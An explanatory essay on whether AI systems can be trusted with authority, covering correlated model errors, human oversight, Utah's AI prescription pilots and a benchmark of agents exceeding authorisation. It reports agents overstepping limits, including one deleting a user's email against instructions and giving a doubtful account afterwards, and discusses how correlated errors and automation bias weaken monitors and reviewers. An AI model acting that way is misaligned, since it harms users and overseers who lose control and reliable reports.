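A third model barely helps if the common cause affects it too. If a tenth of each model's misses are shared, adding a third model reduces the combined miss rate only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent. Extra models can also block more honest claims. If each model wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, and these mistakes are independent, two models together block almost 2 per cent.

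### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that cost was a major obstacle to this approach, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models write them cheaply.

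Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the independence assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a program they had tested extensively.

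Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 17 others were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. In two of those 1,255 cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in different orders. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

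A second program would still have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case only about 1.8 per cent of the time. That is far more than the 0.05 per cent that independence would predict, but comparing the two programs' answers would have revealed about 98 per cent of failures. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They also caution that they tested only one application, with programs much smaller than most real-time systems.

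### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models may have more in common than those students did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same underlying models and test against the same benchmarks. It therefore treats the fact that two models come from different companies as only weak evidence that they will fail independently.

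*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first set and 42 per cent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

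These percentages show how often comparing two wrong answers would fail to reveal a problem, not how often both models are wrong. If two models misread a receipt differently, the company can send it to a clerk, but if both misread it as 4,850 euros, the error goes unnoticed. The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, because they marked an answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

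Later studies measured how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 of the models it tested failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. On those problems, a company using all 67 models would have no right answer to choose from. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. The observed rate was still higher than the study's statistical predictions, which were based on how often pairs of models failed together.

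A majority of models may outvote one that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Models also share errors when they estimate or forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

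Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But bad answer keys probably don't explain most shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied rough numerical estimates, found that different models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on its more robust measures. Removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only 5.3 per cent.

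Combining models is still worthwhile in some jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which combining models made systems more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent. The gain depended mainly on which models the researchers combined. Voting also worked well in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, where each step was easy and errors were close to independent. A company can't infer from exam questions how often two models will miss the same false claim, so it should measure this on its own claims, and measure again whenever either model changes.

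None of these measurements would apply to AI systems with aims of their own, which might look for gaps in their limits or act together to get around them.

A simple limit helps because it works so differently from a language model. A program that refuses any payment above 500 euros doesn't interpret receipts, so a persuasive comment can't change its decision. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about a 2001 paper by Sha, concludes that the key to reliability is a simple, dependable core that performs the critical functions, not how much the parts differ.

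### A person as the backup

A fixed limit covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. A person might notice other dangers, such as a supplier whose address matches an employee's, so companies often plan to have someone watch the AI. In F3269's example of a machine-learning autopilot, an automatic recovery function is the first backup and the pilot is the second. The pilot can switch the autopilot off or take the controls.

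Laws can require human oversight, but they can't ensure that the overseer notices a mistake. When a machine is nearly always right, people tend to accept its answers without looking for evidence against them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They also lose practice, so a clerk who has spent two years confirming an agent's decisions may no longer be good at recognising a suspicious claim.

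People miss many problems even when finding them is their main task. The American radiologists missed about one cancer in eight, and the researchers who looked for harmful side effects in training data did only somewhat better than guessing. Neither group was supervising an AI agent, so their results are only a rough guide. Even HSE's planning figure of one mishandled alarm in ten may be too low for a clerk, because no alarm sounds when an agent approves a false claim.

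Better agents can make supervision harder. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 claims a day and makes one mistake, and a clerk catches 90 per cent of its mistakes, so one gets through every ten days. The company then installs a better agent that makes one mistake every ten days. If the clerk sees so few mistakes that he stops looking for them, one still gets through every ten days, as before.

A supervisor who notices the danger also needs the power and time to act. The student was unconscious as the F-16 fell. His instructor saw it from another aircraft and told him by radio three times to recover, but could do nothing else. The expenses company can give its clerk time by holding each payment for a day, but an AI that drives a bus may leave its supervisor less than a second to act.

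A clerk can also share the agent's mistakes. If he reads only the agent's summary of a receipt, he will see the same wrong amount the agent saw. His check is more independent if he reads the receipt and decides before seeing the agent's decision, but then the agent saves him no work on that claim. The company could have him do this for all large claims and a random sample of the rest.

The company can estimate how often its clerk catches false claims by planting some among those he reviews. If he catches 80 out of 100, his true detection rate is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. The planted claims also keep him in practice. They should closely resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a clerk who catches every crude forgery may still miss a false but plausible explanation that the agent accepted.

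## What has happened where general AI was given authority?

The engineer who answered Shapira predicted that competent engineers would not give a general AI authority until it was measurably reliable. In 2026 a US state let AI systems take part in prescribing medicine, and companies let agents change the software their customers use. However, an AI that its owners call autonomous may still need a person's approval for everything it does.

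### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to approve an AI, made by the health technology company Doctronic, to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce called it "autonomous AI" in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that it was prescribing with "no doctor required". State and federal laws don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

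The contract gave the AI much less power than the headlines suggested. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), the AI can renew only 192 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't start or change a treatment, and it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. For the first 250 patients, it has no authority, because a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it is sent, and from then on they check 5 to 10 per cent each month.

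In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the state's AI prescription programme. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

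The board also argued that overseeing refills is a job for licensed practitioners, and worried about who would be liable if something went wrong. Neither side of the argument about the bus fully answers this objection, because neither a low failure rate nor an explanation of how a bad renewal happened settles who is responsible for it.

### What the first phase can show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 per cent of requests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor usually agreed with the AI, which left about 3 per cent that neither doctor approved. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of requests to doctors, who thought 31 per cent of these referrals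 were overcautious.

These are encouraging results for a first trial, since unnecessary caution usually only takes up a patient's time. But the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and people who check a recommendation may be inclined to accept it. The combined figure of 97 per cent is also lenient, because approval from either doctor was enough. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

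Doctronic says it could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save some patients a wait, but the doctors' verdicts on the old version would be weaker evidence about the new one.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its system disagreed with doctors, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

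The planned phases are too small to show that serious harm is rare. If each of the first 250 patients renews one prescription and none is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 83, by the rule of three. If the second phase also passes without serious harm, that limit falls to about one in 417. The American pharmacies in the earlier study made a clinically important error about once in 900 prescriptions. Dispensing is a different job from deciding on a renewal, but even two phases without serious harm could not show that the AI did as well as those pharmacies.

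The amount of checking in the second phase is also unclear. The state's letter says a doctor will review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases, which would be about 100 of the next 1,000 patients. Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI write first prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the pilot, run by Nolla Health. A patient scans their face with an app and enters their medical history, and the AI scores the acne and chooses a treatment. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription before it is sent. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews them weekly.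 After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month. Each AI-written prescription carries a clinician's name.

Nolla's AI can start a treatment, which Doctronic's can't, but it can choose only from eight medicines that patients put on their skin. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who reacts badly can stop. Weekly reviews would therefore catch many mistakes before they did much harm, but would be far less adequate for a drug whose first dose could cause permanent damage.

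Utah approved two other pilots at the same time (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI will refill existing prescriptions for adults whose conditions are stable, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

The dispute over Doctronic seems to have affected how Utah supervises these projects. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and Nolla met the medical board before its launch. A doctor chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's prescription reviews. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new programme also involves outside evaluators. But John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that an AI practising on its own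 should have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he doesn't think it can.

### An agent with access to an inbox

Private users can give an agent much broader access without a contract or a trial phase. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads work at Meta on making AI do what people intend, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages anyway. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

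The agent had followed the same routine for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it compressed the messages to fit its working memory. But when Yue later asked about the instruction, the agent said it remembered it and had violated it. That doesn't fit well with the instruction having been lost, though the agent's answer may not be reliable.

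Whatever the exact cause, the agent's weeks of good behaviour came under conditions unlike the real ones. Only a sentence in its own instructions kept it from deleting email, and the person supervising it had no working stop button on her phone. A simple program, independent of the agent, could have refused every request to delete a message until the user confirmed it.

In a company, an AI agent can disrupt systems it has no information about. Futurism reports that Sayali Patil, a network engineer, described agents that restart a server to fix a slow connection while three other services are using that server. The restart works as intended, but the other services fail. This is one engineer's account, with no figures for how often this happens.

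### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured this kind of behaviour using 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there from the user's account.

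The agents worked in simulated offices, shops and other settings. They could always finish the task without overstepping, but no technical barrier stopped them from taking the forbidden action. They could also ask questions of a simulated user, who spoke only when asked.

The researchers tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran every model in three scaffolds and at two settings for reasoning effort, which made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one GPT-5.6 combination to 26.6 per cent for one with GLM 5.3. An AI judge decided whether an agent had overstepped, and it agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sample runs.

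| Comparison | Overstepped in the first case | Overstepped in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would or wouldn't cause direct harm | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Agent did or didn't consult the user before finishing | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Chance could explain the difference between harmful and harmless overstepping, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between malicious instructions and ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a shortcut that takes less work than the permitted route. A company that tests its agent only against attackers would miss many of these failures.

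The results count somewhat against both Shapira's and the engineer's arguments. Three of the models completed about 95 per cent of the tasks but overstepped at rates of about 15 to 24 per cent, so skill at the task did not ensure restraint. More thinking did not make the agents overstep more overall, contrary to what the engineer's argument would suggest. With more thinking, GPT-5.6 overstepped less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more.

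Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. On average, an agent finished the task without overstepping 75.7 per cent of the time. If runs were independent and every task equally hard, all three runs would succeed only 43 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 63.6 per cent. The failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks for particular agents, so a company can find many of these tasks by testing and keep the agent away from them.

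The 19.2 per cent rate comes from tasks built around situations where agents had gone wrong before, so the same agents might exceed their authority far less often in everyday work. The study could also understate the problem, because it counted only the forbidden actions listed in advance, and its runs lasted about five minutes. It included no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a human assistant would have done better.

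### Permissions and questions

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, but the study didn't test any remedy, and these agents may have been more careful in other ways too. Agents also have to ask early enough to prevent the overstep. In 68 per cent of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first forbidden action.

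A company can take permissions away from an agent instead of relying on it to ask. An expenses agent that only recommends payments doesn't need access to the bank. But the permissions an agent needs for its job often also let it overstep. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its goals. Spending, sending and deleting each included both necessary and excessive actions. Letting the agent send anything would have allowed the excessive messages, while banning sending would have stopped it from doing its job. Access to private data was easier to restrict because none of the day's goals required it.

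Companies can also watch for agents that use more tools than they need. *OverAct* (2026) divides the number of tools an agent used by the smallest number that would do the job. An expenses agent that needs only the receipt, but also opens the employee's calendar and email, scores 3. A score of 1 doesn't prove good behaviour, because the agent may have used an unnecessary tool in place of a necessary one.

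### Second thoughts among companies

Changing live software is one of the more consequential jobs that companies give to AI agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a fall in trust among readers surveyed by the technology site VentureBeat. In July, 75 per cent of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents either allowed some changes with only automated tests as a check or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56 per cent.

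These percentages include what companies hope to do as well as what they do now. In August only 32 per cent let agents make changes without human review, and they limited this to particular low-risk agents or changes. Another 24 per cent were building systems to allow it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20 to 42 per cent.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with autonomous agents. Even if those 118 had been picked at random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47 to 65 per cent. But respondents chose to take part, and July's were a separate group. More of August's respondents had the final say over buying AI, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share dropped among them too, from 88 to 61 per cent.

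The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools almost doubled between the surveys, from 31 to 59 per cent. Companies seldom change their tools that fast, which suggests that the two groups differed in ways nobody checked. Part of the fall in trust may therefore also come from a change in who answered.

Companies had reasons to become more cautious. Of the August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61 per cent said at least one AI agent or feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. The engineer had expected product tests to expose unreliable AI, but in these cases they did not. The survey doesn't give the number of agents that passed and worked well, so it can't be used to calculate how often agents fail after passing. It also doesn't establish why respondents' plans changed.

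An earlier round of the survey fits the engineer's prediction less well. According to a reprint in Machine Learning Times, two-thirds of respondents let agents make changes without human review or were working towards it, but only one in 20 fully trusted automated tests. Many companies were therefore giving agents authority, or preparing to, based on tests they did not fully trust.

Business leaders still expect agents to gain authority. In a survey for Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61 per cent expected most of the agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Three-quarters agreed that people and agents working together create more value than automation by agents alone.

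### Did competent people wait?

Utah's officials mostly behaved as the engineer predicted. They limited each AI to one job, kept dangerous drugs off the list and required doctors to approve its early decisions. Some of the companies that let agents change live software did not wait for convincing measurements. Neither did Yue, who called her error a "rookie mistake" although her job is to understand how AI goes wrong. If the engineer replied that competent people would have waited, and counted anyone who didn't wait as incompetent, no event could count against the prediction.

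People seem to have considered how much harm a mistake would do as much as how likely it was. A company can often restore the previous version of its software, and a patient can stop using an acne cream. It can be reasonable to give AI some authority over decisions like these before its failure rate is known, because the rate can then be estimated from the work itself. This is reasonable only if someone can detect the mistakes in time and undo them. Yue could do neither from her phone, and the engineers in Patil's example could not undo the disruption to the other services.

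There isn't yet enough evidence to test Shapira's forecast that people will trust general AI once it fails less often than humans do. Utah has published how often doctors agree with Doctronic's AI, but not how often doctors make mistakes when they renew the same drugs. Zhang and colleagues' study included no human assistants for comparison, and the companies in VentureBeat's survey reported failures by AI without comparable figures for their programmers. Waymo has published a comparison of its driverless taxis with human drivers, but the taxis can't do any other job, so they aren't general AI.
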